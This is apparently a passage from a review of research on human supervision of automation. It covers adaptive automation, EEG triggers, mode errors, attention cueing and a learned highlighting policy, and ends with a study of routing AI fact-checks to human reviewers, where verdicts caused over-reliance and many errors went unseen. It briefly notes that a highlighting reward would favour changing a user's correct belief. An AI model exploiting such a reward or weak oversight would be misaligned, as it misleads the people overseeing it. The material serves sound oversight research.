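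The adaptive aid's much better result is hard to explain. The 16 participants each completed four adaptive missions, and the software took over in 60 of those 64, at the same point as in the fixed missions. Participants therefore received nearly identical help in the two conditions, and the statistical results stayed the same when the researchers left out the people who had not received it. Matching help to need is thus very unlikely to explain the extra 15 percentage points. The difference may have been due to chance, even though it was statistically significant (p < 0.02).

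Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that adaptive help evened out performance among participants. In the first of the easier missions, three participants noticed enough map changes to go without the aid, and the 13 who received it had caught up with them by the second half. Some of that would have happened without the aid, because in a test of only four changes, a few people will pass by luck and then do less well on the next four.

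The comparison with manual control is more convincing. People who no longer had to identify targets noticed about twice as many changes on the map. But these changes were mission events, not software errors, and the researchers did not measure whether participants noticed when the target recogniser was wrong. The experiment therefore supports using automation to free attention, but it does not show whether people use any of that attention to monitor the automation.

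The 1996 and 2009 experiments responded to low scores in opposite ways. The first took automation away from operators who missed too many engine faults, while the second gave some to operators who missed too many map changes. Either response can be right, because an operator may miss events from having too little to do or too much. The score alone does not reveal the cause, and a system that picks the wrong response will add work for an operator who is already overloaded or remove it from one who has stopped paying attention.

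In an experiment published in 2004, David Kaber and Mica Endsley varied the level and timing of automation while people performed a dynamic control task and monitored a gauge. The level of automation had the most influence on the main task. People performed best at low levels. Intermediate levels gave them better situation awareness, but this did not improve their performance or reduce their workload. Timing had the most influence on gauge monitoring, which improved when the main task was automated for a larger share of the time. The two effects did not simply add up, so choosing the best level and the best schedule separately would not necessarily produce the best combination.

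That result is in some tension with the case for manual interludes. Longer automation helped people monitor something else, whereas in the 1996 experiment long automation made them worse at monitoring the automated task itself. A supervisor who must catch the machine's errors is in a situation closer to the 1996 experiment.

### Signals from the brain and the heart

An operator who is only watching may produce no performance scores at all, but still produces physiological signals. In 1995 Pope, Bogart and Bartolome developed a system that estimates engagement from electrical activity recorded at the scalp (EEG):

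engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta).

Beta is the power of fast brain waves, which tend to increase with alertness, and alpha and theta are the power of slower waves. In the usual arrangement, the system returns a task to the operator when engagement drops and automates it when engagement rises. In several experiments by Freeman, Prinzel and others, people steered better by hand with this arrangement.

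Bailey and colleagues tested whether using brain signals to switch steering between manual and automatic helped with tasks other than steering. For half of their 40 students, the student's own EEG controlled the switches. Each of the others got the same switches as a partner in the first group, regardless of their own brain activity. The students also managed resources and watched for failures of an automated system.

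Performance did not differ significantly between students whose own EEG controlled the switching and their partners, whose switches could be well timed only by accident. Either the timing matters little in this sort of task, or the EEG signal was too crude to time the switches well. Students prone to complacency did have better situation awareness when their own EEG controlled the switching, and they are the people who might need it.

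Researchers can rarely count misfires directly, because that requires an independent measure of when the operator needed help. They can more easily test whether a classifier recognises a workload they have set. In 2003 Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell trained neural networks on brain, eye, heart and breathing signals from seven people doing simulated flight tasks. The networks correctly identified the easy condition 82% of the time and the difficult one 86% of the time, so about one reading in six was wrong under laboratory conditions with networks fitted to the individual. According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, later work by the same pair showed that automation customised to the individual had more potential than automation based on group averages.

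A small error rate can still cause many wrong switches. The system used by Bailey and colleagues updated its index every two seconds, or 1,800 times an hour. If one update in a hundred caused a wrong switch, the system would wrongly reassign the task 18 times an hour. In practice the errors would cluster, because each reading covered the previous 20 seconds and so overlapped heavily with the one before.

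What the system does after a trigger also matters. Lagu's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, compared triggers based on performance with triggers based on heart rate. The system responded by either reallocating a whole task or transforming part of it. Adaptive allocation generally reduced errors, but people made nearly 114% more errors when a heart-rate trigger led to a partial change than with the other combinations. Those combinations, which included heart-rate triggers that reallocated a whole task, did not differ significantly from one another, so heart rate was not a bad trigger in itself.

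Sensors have improved over three decades, but their readings are still hard to interpret. A racing heart might mean that the operator is overloaded, or that the operator has just noticed something important and should be left alone. In *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, Vogl (2026) argues that detecting a change in an operator's condition does not establish what the change means psychologically, how it affects the work or whether automation should step in. Vogl proposes that a system should meet a separate standard of evidence at each of these steps before it acts.

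### Automation surprises

Billings and Woods warned, with good reason, that adaptive automation may be unpredictable. An operator learns to predict an ordinary autopilot from its settings and the aircraft's behaviour. To predict an adaptive one, the operator would also need to know which measure triggers a change and its current reading. That measure could be the operator's own heart rate or recent score, so the automation might behave differently in the same situation on two consecutive days. The operator would have one more thing to monitor, possibly at the busiest moment of the mission.

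Research with airline pilots in the early 1990s had already found this sort of confusion. Nadine Sarter and Woods found that even experienced crews lost track of which mode the flight automation was in and were surprised by what it did next. A mode error is an action that suits the mode the operator believes the automation is in, but not the mode it is actually in. The classic example is an Airbus A320 that hit a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992. One probable explanation is that the crew entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode in which the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute.

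Adaptive automation was not involved in that accident, and pilots choose many of the modes that confuse them. Mode changes that happen without a command, such as when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, are a closer analogy to adaptive automation. The cockpit findings are therefore evidence against having many opaque modes in general. Adaptive switching adds changes the operator did not request, but letting the operator control the switching would not eliminate mode confusion.

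Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe experiments for the US Air Force that support the same conclusion. Operators first assigned new tasks to several drones and then planned routes for them. Each step had either a low or a high level of automation. People completed both steps faster when the levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. Similar levels again worked better in a second experiment with a heavier workload, and Ruff and Calhoun interpreted the difference as evidence of mode errors. They warned that fine adjustments to the level of automation within a mission could cancel its benefit.

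This is a problem for the more ambitious forms of adaptive automation, which are meant to adjust each task separately and from minute to minute. The change in the 1996 experiment was much coarser, since a single task switched between person and machine twice, at the start and end of a ten-minute interlude.

### Letting the operator decide

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* cites Billings and Woods's criticism of automation that changes by itself and points to a 2007 reply by Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman. Miller and Parasuraman accepted much of the criticism and proposed that operators delegate to machines as supervisors delegate to people. They modeled this on a sports team's playbook. An operator could call a whole "play", such as the surveillance of an area, and leave the details to the software, or could specify the route and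 timing of particular steps. This requires the operator and software to share a breakdown of the task into goals and subtasks.

Delegation makes the automation easier to predict because the operator starts each change. Perceptronics Solutions (2007) describes delegation as a method that leaves the user in charge of the adaptation. However, the operator must also decide what to delegate and when, and experiments comparing the two approaches have produced conflicting results on how much work this adds.

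In Bailey and colleagues' second experiment, students pressed a button to automate the steering, while yoked partners received the same switches without control over them. The students with the button managed resources worse and reported a higher workload than their partners. Those who pressed it more often also steered worse. The button group also reported a higher workload than the students in the first experiment whose EEG had controlled the switching, but there was no other significant difference between those two groups.

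However, each press of the button turned on the automation for only ten seconds. In the yoked experiment in Morrison's collection, each request turned it on for two minutes. Although a warning appeared on the screen before each change the computer made, switching still seemed to be less disruptive when operators controlled it. The two results are compatible if people tire from the number of decisions they make. Having to request automation six times a minute is a second task, whereas calling a play and leaving it running for ten minutes adds hardly any work.

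A longer series of experiments on simulated process control, by Jürgen Sauer and colleagues, favours operator control in other respects. Operators with adaptable automation managed the system more actively and were more self-confident, according to *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of research since 2000. Automation triggered by performance sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. People may find it stressful when a machine takes work away because they are doing badly. Bailey and colleagues found the opposite effect on workload, but they used a different trigger. Across the studies in the meta-analysis, adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Johnson found risks when performance-based switching was opaque or badly timed, and healthier trust when users could see the changes and quickly override them.

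Gloria Calhoun, who worked on the Air Force experiments, favored letting operators control the level of automation in her 2022 review, *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*. In one of her team's earlier studies, pilots could switch among four control modes, from manual control to high-level plays. The approach looked promising, and participants wanted even more flexibility, including several modes within a single task. That would give them more control, but similar mixing seemed to cause mode errors in the studies with two levels.

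Operators also have to notice that they need help, which is hardest when they need it most. In an experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur, also in Morrison's collection, people could automate steering whenever they wanted during two periods of a 100-minute session. In the first period, those who managed fuel badly used the automation more than others did. In the second, when participants reported more fatigue, those who managed fuel badly used it little. Average fuel error rose from 522 to 1,178 gallons between the periods, while average time under automation fell from 280 to 168 seconds. The fall in use was not statistically significant because people varied so much.

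Choice also does not necessarily improve decisions about when to trust a machine. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people supervising uninhabited vehicles select how much information a decision aid gave about its advice. Having this choice did not make people more accurate in using the aid than a fixed setting did, although the researchers had reason to expect that people would make better use of information they had asked for.

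On this evidence, neither approach is clearly better. Operators who control the automation tend to stay more active, but there is little proof that they catch more of its errors, and the burden of frequent small decisions can outweigh the benefits. Control seems worth the effort for a supervisor who is rested and can hand over work in large pieces. For a tired or overloaded supervisor, who may never ask for help, a system that proposes a change and lets the person refuse it has an advantage over giving either the person or the system full control. One trial in Morrison's collection tested a similar design, in which operators could override a return to manual monitoring triggered by their own poor performance. The first results showed no clear difference from a forced return or a return at a fixed time.

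### Manual skill and announced changes

All of the experiments with manual interludes depend on operators being able to do the task by hand. After a little practice, people who had never flown could find about three quarters of the engine malfunctions without help. The interlude therefore gave them ten minutes of mostly successful detection, which reminded them what a malfunction looked like and how often one occurred. If a task were too fast or too difficult for them, they would mostly miss faults during those ten minutes. Months of automation could also weaken the manual skill that makes the interlude useful, but the sessions were too short to show whether this happens. It is a separate question whether a person who reviews an AI system's work could take the task back at all.

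The operators also knew about the changes. In the 1993 account of the interlude, the researchers warned participants before the engine task went back to the software. In the 2009 experiment, a voice over the loudspeaker and a message on the screen announced that the target recogniser was available. Steering hardly needs an announcement, since the operator sees the cursor drift as soon as the automation switches off. But an engine display can look the same whether the software or the operator is responsible for the engine. Without a warning, an operator might keep relying on software that had stopped monitoring the engine, and nobody would be watching for a malfunction.

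## What happens when the display decides where the operator looks?

An interface can change what the operator notices even when it leaves every task with the operator. It might turn one icon red, draw a box around a vehicle or put an arrow at the edge of the screen. Researchers call this attention cueing. Most people will look at the red icon first, even though everything else stays on the display and they can still look anywhere.

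The psychologist Michael Posner studied the basic effect in 1980, using cues that pointed to the right place 80% of the time. People did better than usual when the cue was right and worse when it was wrong. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, uses a simple model of search to predict how much a good cue can gain. If a person inspects objects one at a time and stops at the target, the average search takes

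time = *a* + *t* × *N* / 2,

where *N* is the number of objects, *t* is the time needed to inspect one of them, and *a* is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The division by two is there because the target turns up, on average, halfway through the search. With a perfect cue the person inspects one object, and the time falls to *a* + *t*. For 32 objects at half a second each, that cuts the inspection time from eight seconds to half a second.

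The cue saves time only by letting the person skip objects. Suppose a second, unmarked target is among the 32. In an unaided search, the person has an even chance of finding it before reaching the first target and stopping. A perfect cue removes that chance, unless the person happens to notice the second target on the way to the first.

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, measured how much cues that were always right helped people find objects. Participants sat in a room with 32 toy-block objects arranged in a half circle and wore a headset that overlays graphics on the real scene. They saw a target object and then had to find it in the room. Without help, they took 10.2 seconds on average and made errors on 18.8% of trials. An arrow pointing to the target cut these figures to 4.87 seconds and 7.3%. Showing the target's location sped up the search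 more than showing its appearance. A small map with the target highlighted cut the average time to 6.67 seconds, while a picture of the target cut it only to 9.21 seconds.

The gain in speed was large, but the gain in accuracy only just reached significance (p = 0.048). Warden and colleagues suspected that some people followed the arrow or map without checking that the object was the one they had seen. That habit did no harm in this experiment, because the cues were always correct and each search had only one target.

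### The target without an arrow

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested how well people find targets that a display does not cue. Sixteen people, half of them Army personnel, sat in a room whose walls showed hilly terrain and wore glasses that simulated a helmet display. On each trial they searched for a camouflaged tank, soldier or land mine, without knowing which it would be. An arrow pointed towards every tank, half of the mines and none of the soldiers, and turned into a box once the cued target came into view.

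On one trial in ten, the terrain also contained a nuclear device, and the arrow never pointed to it. The researchers made the device easy to find. They gave it more contrast with the background than the other targets had, and placed it within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier, where the participant's view was likely to pass over it. They told participants that reporting the device took priority over reporting anything else.

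Participants found about 98% of the tanks and soldiers. They reported 72% of the devices that appeared near an unmarked soldier, but only 53% of those near a marked tank. Yeh and colleagues called this cognitive tunnelling. Later researchers usually call it attentional tunnelling, which means attending to one source of information for too long and missing something elsewhere.

The arrow's benefit is clearest for mines, which appeared both with and without it. People found the marked mines much faster, but they also found nearly all of the unmarked ones. Because they could search for as long as they needed, the arrow saved time on the targets it marked without increasing the number they caught. It also lowered the catch rate for the most important target. Under a deadline, people could probably have used some of the saved time to catch more targets.

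The arrow may not account for the whole gap of 19 percentage points. It always accompanied tanks and never soldiers, so any tendency of tanks to hold attention better than soldiers would also have contributed. Each trial also ended when the participant reported one object, so someone who reported the tank could not go on to find the device. People would presumably miss fewer devices in a job where the search continues after the first find, though an operator with other work waiting might move on just as quickly.

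Graphics can also obscure the operator's view. Warden and colleagues summarize the studies that Yeh and others carried out between 1999 and 2003, in which cues on a helmet display helped more than similar cues on a display that people had to look down at. But the overlaid graphics also made small unmarked targets harder to detect, an effect called overlay clutter. Clutter may cause some of the misses that researchers attribute to attention, and a designer could reduce those by drawing less.

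### Better cues and narrower attention

In the nuclear-device experiment, the arrow was "100% reliable" in that it never marked a false target, but it also never marked the most important target. A cue can fail by marking the wrong thing or by leaving out something important, and a reliability figure may cover only the first kind of failure. An operator who hears that a highlighting system is 99% reliable could easily think it highlights 99% of the problems.

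In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens varied how often the cues were right. Sixteen military personnel piloted an uninhabited aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets, using cues that were right either always or 75% of the time. As before, cues helped people find the expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller with the less reliable cues. Yeh (2000) likewise reports in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* that people found unexpected targets next to a marked object more often when the cues were only partly reliable.

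People treat alarms similarly, checking them less as they become more reliable. Designers have no easy remedy, because operators have more reason to ignore the rest of the scene when cues are more accurate, but lose much of the help when cues are made less accurate to keep them looking around. Cues that cover more of the important targets would be an improvement, since fewer targets would depend on the operator's own search.

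A rough calculation shows how much coverage a cue needs. Let *s* be the share of targets that the system marks, *g* the improvement in the catch rate for those, and *l* the loss for the rest. Cueing raises the number of catches if

*s* × *g* > (1 − *s*) × *l*.

The arrow in Warden and colleagues' room reduced errors by 11.5 percentage points, and the gap in the nuclear-device experiment was 19 points. These figures come from different tasks, so combining them is only illustrative, but together they imply that the system would have to mark more than 62% of the targets for the cues to help more than they hurt. If each unmarked target mattered five times as much as a marked one, that threshold would rise to 89%. Unmarked targets may well matter more, because designers can only build cues for problems they have thought of.

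Recent evidence for tunnelling is weaker than the early results. In three experiments, Warden had people search for a routine target, which was sometimes cued. A rarer and more important target could also appear, without a cue. The experiments used a wide desktop display, an augmented-reality headset and a moving virtual scene. Cues made search more efficient in all three, but produced only a trend towards missing the important target.

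People's tendency to follow wrong cues was clearer. It appeared across Warden's experiments and was slightly stronger when two cues appeared at once. Warden also cites earlier evidence, including *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), in which 56 people searched a room containing 48 objects. So there is better evidence that wrong cues mislead people than that correct cues make them miss other things, even though the second problem is the greater worry for someone supervising an AI system.

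One way to limit both is to make a cue vaguer when it is less certain. Warden's review describes research by Greenwood and Parasuraman in which small, precise cues worked best when cues were reliable, and larger, less precise cues were better suited to unreliable cueing. An arrow towards the general area of a target still leaves the operator to search that area, and they may notice other things as they search.

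### Lists and recommendations

An aid can also influence a choice between options that are all on the screen. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* describes a 2007 experiment in which Rovira and colleagues tested this with a simulated battlefield. Participants had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. One window showed a map with the enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and headquarters. Another contained an automated aid, which came in four versions.

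| Version | What the aid showed |
|---|---|
| Information | Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with details such as the distance between them |
| Low decision automation | All possible pairings, in order of priority |
| Medium decision automation | The three best pairings |
| High decision automation | The single best pairing |

The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time. When they were right, all of them improved accuracy. The decision aids helped more than the information list, especially when they narrowed the choice further. They also made people faster, which matters a lot in this kind of task. When the aids were wrong, however, accuracy fell drastically with all three decision aids but not with the information list. Crocoll and Coury had found a similar contrast in 1990 in an air-defence task, where imperfect advice did more harm as a recommendation than as information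 about a target's status.

The drop was especially large with the aid that was right 80% of the time, another case of people checking less when a machine is rarely wrong. Good aids can mislead people in other tasks too. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which about half of the participants followed an automated system's wrong diagnosis of a fault.

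A more accurate aid can do more harm per mistake and still do less harm overall, because it makes fewer mistakes. In 100 decisions, the aid that is right 80% of the time gives 20 wrong recommendations and the one that is right 60% of the time gives 40. The better aid would do more total damage only if each of its mistakes lowered accuracy by more than twice as much. It also has 80 chances to help instead of 60. The 80% aid improves average accuracy as long as the benefit of a correct recommendation is more than a quarter of the loss from a wrong one. For the 60% aid, the benefit has to be more than two thirds of the loss. An organisation that cares about average accuracy might reasonably choose the 80% aid, while one that cannot tolerate certain mistakes might prefer the list.

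Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo give two reasons for the list's advantage. The list does not rate the options, so the operator still has to evaluate them and is less exposed to a bad assessment. It also keeps the raw data in view. They add that people who receive recommendations may stop looking for alternatives of their own.

The first explanation fits the experiment better than the second. The map stayed on the screen with every version of the aid, so participants who got a wrong recommendation could have checked it against the positions of the units. The lowest level of decision automation listed every option and only ranked them, yet accuracy still fell sharply when the ranking was wrong. Having the raw record in view was therefore not enough to protect people. The experiment could not show whether it is necessary, because no version of the aid removed the map.

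### Does a filter count as information?

A filter that chooses which reports reach the operator counts as information automation in the four-stage model, but it lacks both features that are supposed to make such automation safe. It removes part of the raw record, and it makes a value judgment, because choosing ten reports out of a hundred means treating those ten as more important than the other ninety.

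In that respect, a filter is more like the aid that showed the three best pairings than the plain list. The operator may not notice this, because ten unranked reports look like neutral information. Someone who has only those ten may assess each one carefully and independently, and could judge them as well as operators judged the options on Rovira's information list, while the errors in the other ninety go unexamined.

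Rovira's participants could in principle have caught every wrong recommendation by looking at the map. An operator using a filtered display can check for omissions only by opening the unfiltered log. The experiment therefore measured the share of displayed errors that people catch, not how many errors a filter hides. Its results support giving people evidence without a verdict, but only if the software has not already selected that evidence. Researchers have also tried withholding the verdict from reviewers of AI-written text.

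Highlighting is an intermediate case because it leaves everything on the screen, as an information aid should, but also ranks the contents by importance. The wrong priority list and the unmarked nuclear device both suggest that this ranking can do harm even when nothing is hidden. Highlighting still has an advantage over filtering, because an operator who becomes suspicious can look at the unmarked items straight away.

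### A highlighting policy that learns

Designers usually write highlighting rules by hand, such as "mark every critical reading for five seconds". In *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026) had software learn when to highlight. Their operator oversees four delivery drones on a dashboard that shows eight icons per drone, for attributes such as speed, battery level and whether the rotors work. The software can highlight any combination of the 32 icons.

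It is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher reward. Training on real operators would be slow, expensive and possibly dangerous, so the researchers simulated the operator as well as the drones. The simulation tracks the value each icon displays and the value the user believes it has, which are the same at the start. Each step then goes as follows.

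1. The drones move on by a fixed interval, and some of their readings change.
2. The software chooses which icons to highlight.
3. A model of eye movements estimates how likely the user is to look at each icon, and the simulation picks one icon at random according to those probabilities.
4. The user's belief about that icon becomes correct. The other beliefs stay as they were, so they go out of date as the readings change.
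5. The software receives its reward.

The reward is never positive. It consists of two penalties:

reward = − (sum over all icons of *w* × |displayed value − believed value|) − *H* × *n*.

The weight *w* is the importance of an attribute, 100 for the rotors and 1 for the distance to the drone's destination. *n* is the number of highlights on the screen, and *H* is the penalty for each one, which Klößner and colleagues set at 500. The software does best when it keeps the user's beliefs about important attributes accurate with as few highlights as possible.

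Suppose a rotor fails and the user believes it is still running. The display codes a working rotor as 1 and a failed one as 0, so the gap between the user's belief and the rotor's actual state is 1, and the penalty is 100 per step. Highlighting the rotor's icon adds a penalty of 500 for every step the highlight stays on. A one-step highlight therefore lowers the total penalty only if the user notices the failure more than five steps sooner, and a two-step highlight only if the user notices it more than ten steps sooner. If the user would have looked at the rotor within the next few steps anyway, not highlighting the icon gives the lower penalty.

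The software also values future rewards less than immediate ones, by 5% per step. Five saved steps are then worth about 452 and six about 530, so a highlight lasting one step still has to save six. But the saving is uncertain, because the user may not look at the highlighted icon. Imagine a user whose glance is equally likely to fall on any of the 32 icons. Without a highlight, the expected penalty for not knowing about the failed rotor adds up to

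100 / (1 − 0.95 × 31/32) ≈ 1,255.

If a highlight raises the chance of a glance from 1/32 to *q*, it saves (*q* − 1/32) × 1,255 on average, which is more than 500 only if *q* is above about 0.43. If the eye-movement model predicts a 40% chance that the user will look at a highlighted rotor, the best policy under this reward is to leave a failed rotor unmarked. The real threshold would be somewhat higher, since a user who glances at the rotor has one less glance for the other icons.

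Highlights carry a penalty because they take up attention that the user then cannot give to other information. A highlight on a drone's wind speed, for example, might lead the user to miss a change in the same drone's rotor. For this point, Klößner and colleagues cite a 2025 study by two of Klößner's co-authors, Zekun Wu and Anna Maria Feit, of how highlights that come and go affect where people look in a monitoring task. The eye-movement model also comes from that study, in which Wu and Feit adapted a network for predicting attention in video.

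In one reported case, the learned policy avoided this. A drone met dangerous wind just as a faulty rotor recovered. The software highlighted the rotor, and the simulated user looked first at the wind speed and then at the rotor. The software then removed the highlight and left the wind speed unmarked, since the user already knew about it. A fixed rule might have needlessly highlighted the wind speed and drawn the user's eye away from the rotor.

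The results are preliminary. Klößner and colleagues judged the policy by looking at examples, and did not report how many critical events it highlighted or how many a rule would have. It often marked events such as a rotor failure, but sometimes showed no highlight when one would probably have helped. They explain that the policy depends heavily on the eye-movement model and the penalty for highlighting. It shows no highlights if the penalty is too high or the model predicts that the user won't look, while opposite settings make it distracting. No real operator has used the policy, but the researchers plan to test it with real users.

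The simulated user learns an icon's value whenever its gaze lands there, but real users would not always do so. Yeh and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes failed to detect a target that passed through their field of view. If an operator looks at the rotor icon while thinking about something else, the software will record that the operator knows about the failure and may remove the highlight when the operator most needs it.

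Real operators also draw conclusions from the absence of a highlight. If a fixed rule marks every critical reading and works correctly, an unmarked icon means the reading is normal. Under the learned policy, it can also mean that the software estimates that the operator already knows about the problem, or that a highlight would do more harm than good. The operator cannot tell which of these is true without reading the icon. Someone who gets used to the policy may stop reading unmarked icons, and the simulation would not reveal this because it does not model trust in unmarked icons growing with experience.

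The reward also doesn't account for errors in the dashboard itself, because it compares the user's belief with the displayed value, not the true one. If a sensor reports a failed rotor as running and the user believes it, the gap is zero and the software has no incentive to highlight anything. A user who correctly suspected the failure would count as mistaken, and the software would receive a higher reward for changing that user's mind.

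## Does choosing cases and evidence for reviewers of AI output make them more accurate?

A developer measuring how often its chatbot's answers are true soon has more sentences than human reviewers can check. One solution is to have a second AI system check every sentence and send reviewers only those on which it has low confidence. This is confidence-based routing, which filters whole cases instead of icons or reports. The checker can also pass on what it found on the web, so the interface has to select which evidence to show as well.

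Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested choosing both cases and evidence for reviewers at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They used 1,918 sentences that the company's Gemini chatbot had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people trained in fact-checking judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

### Routing by self-agreement

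The checker is a language model with a search engine. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches for evidence on each, selects quotations, explains what they show and gives an overall verdict. Its answers vary from run to run, and the routing algorithm uses this variation to measure its uncertainty.

1. Run the checker 50 times on the same sentence.
2. Discard the runs that break the required format, which leaves about 33 on average.
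3. Take the most common verdict among the rest.
4. Calculate the checker's confidence, which is the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict.
5. Accept the verdict if the confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise, send the sentence to human reviewers and use their majority verdict.

If 28 of 35 remaining runs give the verdict "accurate", the confidence is 80%. This is above the 62% threshold used in the main analysis, so the software accepts the verdict and no person sees the sentence. If only 20 of the runs give that verdict, the confidence is 57% and the sentence goes to the reviewers.

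The checker alone was right about 87.7% of the sentences. In the first wave of the experiment, 475 people recruited online checked the same sentences without help. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. Their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, although an appendix gives 84.7%. Routing raised accuracy to 89.3%, significantly better than the checker alone (p = 0.012).

People who were worse than the checker overall could still improve its results because they were better on the sentences they received. Only 280 sentences fell at or below the threshold. On those, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of reviewers 71.3%. The overall gain is the difference between these figures, multiplied by the share of sentences that went to people:

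(280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

That is about 30 fewer wrong verdicts. Some of the gain may not recur with new sentences, because the researchers chose the threshold and measured accuracy on the same sentences.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then varied what reviewers saw next to each sentence. They divided people into ten groups of about 72. One group had no assistance. The others saw different parts of the checker's work, such as its search results, the quotations it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. In a "debate" condition, reviewers saw two complete write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Reviewers in every group could also search the web.

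The table shows how often individual reviewers were right about the 280 routed sentences, or how they compared with the unassisted group. The row for evidence and reasoning covers two groups.

| What reviewers saw | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
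| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% (better) | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Selected evidence helped reviewers when the checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A verdict combined with reasoning or a confidence score led to over-reliance. The group that saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict had an overall accuracy of 69.8%. If its members were right on 86% of the sentences the checker got right, they must have been right on only about 45% of the sentences it got wrong, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

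In Rovira's earlier battlefield experiment, too, wrong recommendations did more damage than imperfect information. But the case for the evidence display is weaker than the case against verdicts with reasoning. The evidence display was the only one that raised overall accuracy significantly, from 67.3% to 73.3%, and with nine displays to compare, one result at p = 0.023 could be due to chance. Accuracy with the evidence display also did not differ significantly from accuracy with most of the other displays. Both displays that combined reasoning with a verdict reduced accuracy on the checker's errors at p < 0.001.

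Paying reviewers for accuracy did not solve the problem. In a follow-up, reviewers could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. The bonus raised unassisted reviewers' accuracy on the sentences the checker had got wrong from about 61% to 67%. Reviewers who saw the checker's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on such sentences than those without assistance. So this over-reliance does not seem to come from reviewers placing little value on catching errors, though that might explain some of the poor monitoring in the older laboratory experiments.

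The best display also depends on which sentences are routed to reviewers. Adding reasoning and a verdict to the evidence raised accuracy by about 7 points when the checker was right and lowered it by about 19 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the fuller display gives better average accuracy if the checker is right more than about 74% of the time. The checker was right much less often than that on the routed sentences, but more often on the full set. Jain and colleagues also found that some fuller displays beat evidence alone at higher confidence levels. A developer who tested displays on all the sentences could therefore pick the wrong one for the sentences reviewers get.

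Average accuracy can also favour a display that makes people worse at catching errors. If the same rates held across the full set, reviewers with the fuller display would be right about 81% of the time, compared with 77% for those shown evidence alone, but they would catch only 45% of the checker's errors, compared with 64%. An organisation that uses human reviewers specifically to catch errors should therefore prefer to show them evidence alone.

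The experiment does not establish that selected evidence is harmless, because it did not separately test what happens when the quotations themselves are misleading. The researchers sorted sentences by whether the checker's final verdict was wrong, but a checker can find the right quotations and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Reviewers may therefore have had good evidence even when the verdict was wrong.

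### The errors that no reviewer sees

Jain and colleagues do not report how many errors the filter hides from reviewers, but their published accuracy figures allow an estimate. The checker misjudged 12.3% of the 1,918 sentences, or about 236, and 39.5% of the 280 routed sentences, or about 111. The remaining errors, about 125 and more than half of the total, were in sentences that no reviewer saw.

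That limits what any improvement in the display can achieve. Even reviewers who made no mistakes could raise overall accuracy only to about 93.5%, because the 125 hidden errors would remain. The filter shows reviewers about 0.47 of the errors (the share *r* used earlier). An individual reviewer without assistance catches 61.5% of those, or about 29% of all the checker's errors. Showing evidence raises the total to about 30%, while showing reasoning with a verdict lowers it to about 21%.

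Some of the 125 may not be errors. When the checker confidently disagrees with the fact-checkers, the fact-checkers are sometimes wrong, although Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the fact-checkers' verdicts and found them very accurate. The total also includes both true sentences that the checker rejected and false sentences that it passed. A developer worried about misinformation would care mostly about the false sentences that it passed.

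Routing still directed the reviewers' effort well. The routed sentences made up 15% of the total and contained 47% of the checker's errors. The checker was wrong on about two in five of them, compared with about one in 13 of the rest. To look for the other 125 errors, reviewers would have had to read nearly six times as many sentences as were routed to them.

Sending reviewers more sentences would not have helped either. Any threshold above 0.74 removed the advantage over the checker alone, because reviewers would have overturned too many correct verdicts. If their majority vote had replaced the checker on every sentence, it would have produced about 290 to 370 wrong verdicts, depending on which of the two published accuracy figures is right, compared with the checker's 236. Reviewers might well have caught more of the checker's errors that way, but they would have added many of their own.

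The hidden errors also tend to be the ones that recur across runs, because self-agreement reveals only those that vary. If the top search result is a plausible but mistaken web page, most of the runs may rely on it and reach the same wrong verdict, which the algorithm will then accept without review. Reviewers who see only the routed sentences learn which questions produce inconsistent verdicts, but they may never discover what the checker consistently gets wrong unless someone audits the accepted verdicts.

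### What changes with practice

After comparing the nine displays, Jain and colleagues collected more verdicts with the evidence display so that they could use majority votes. Reviewers with evidence judged 84.5% of the routed sentences correctly, which brought the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%, significantly better than the 89.3% from routing to people without assistance. But people from all the earlier experiments could take part, so some had more practice than the unassisted reviewers.

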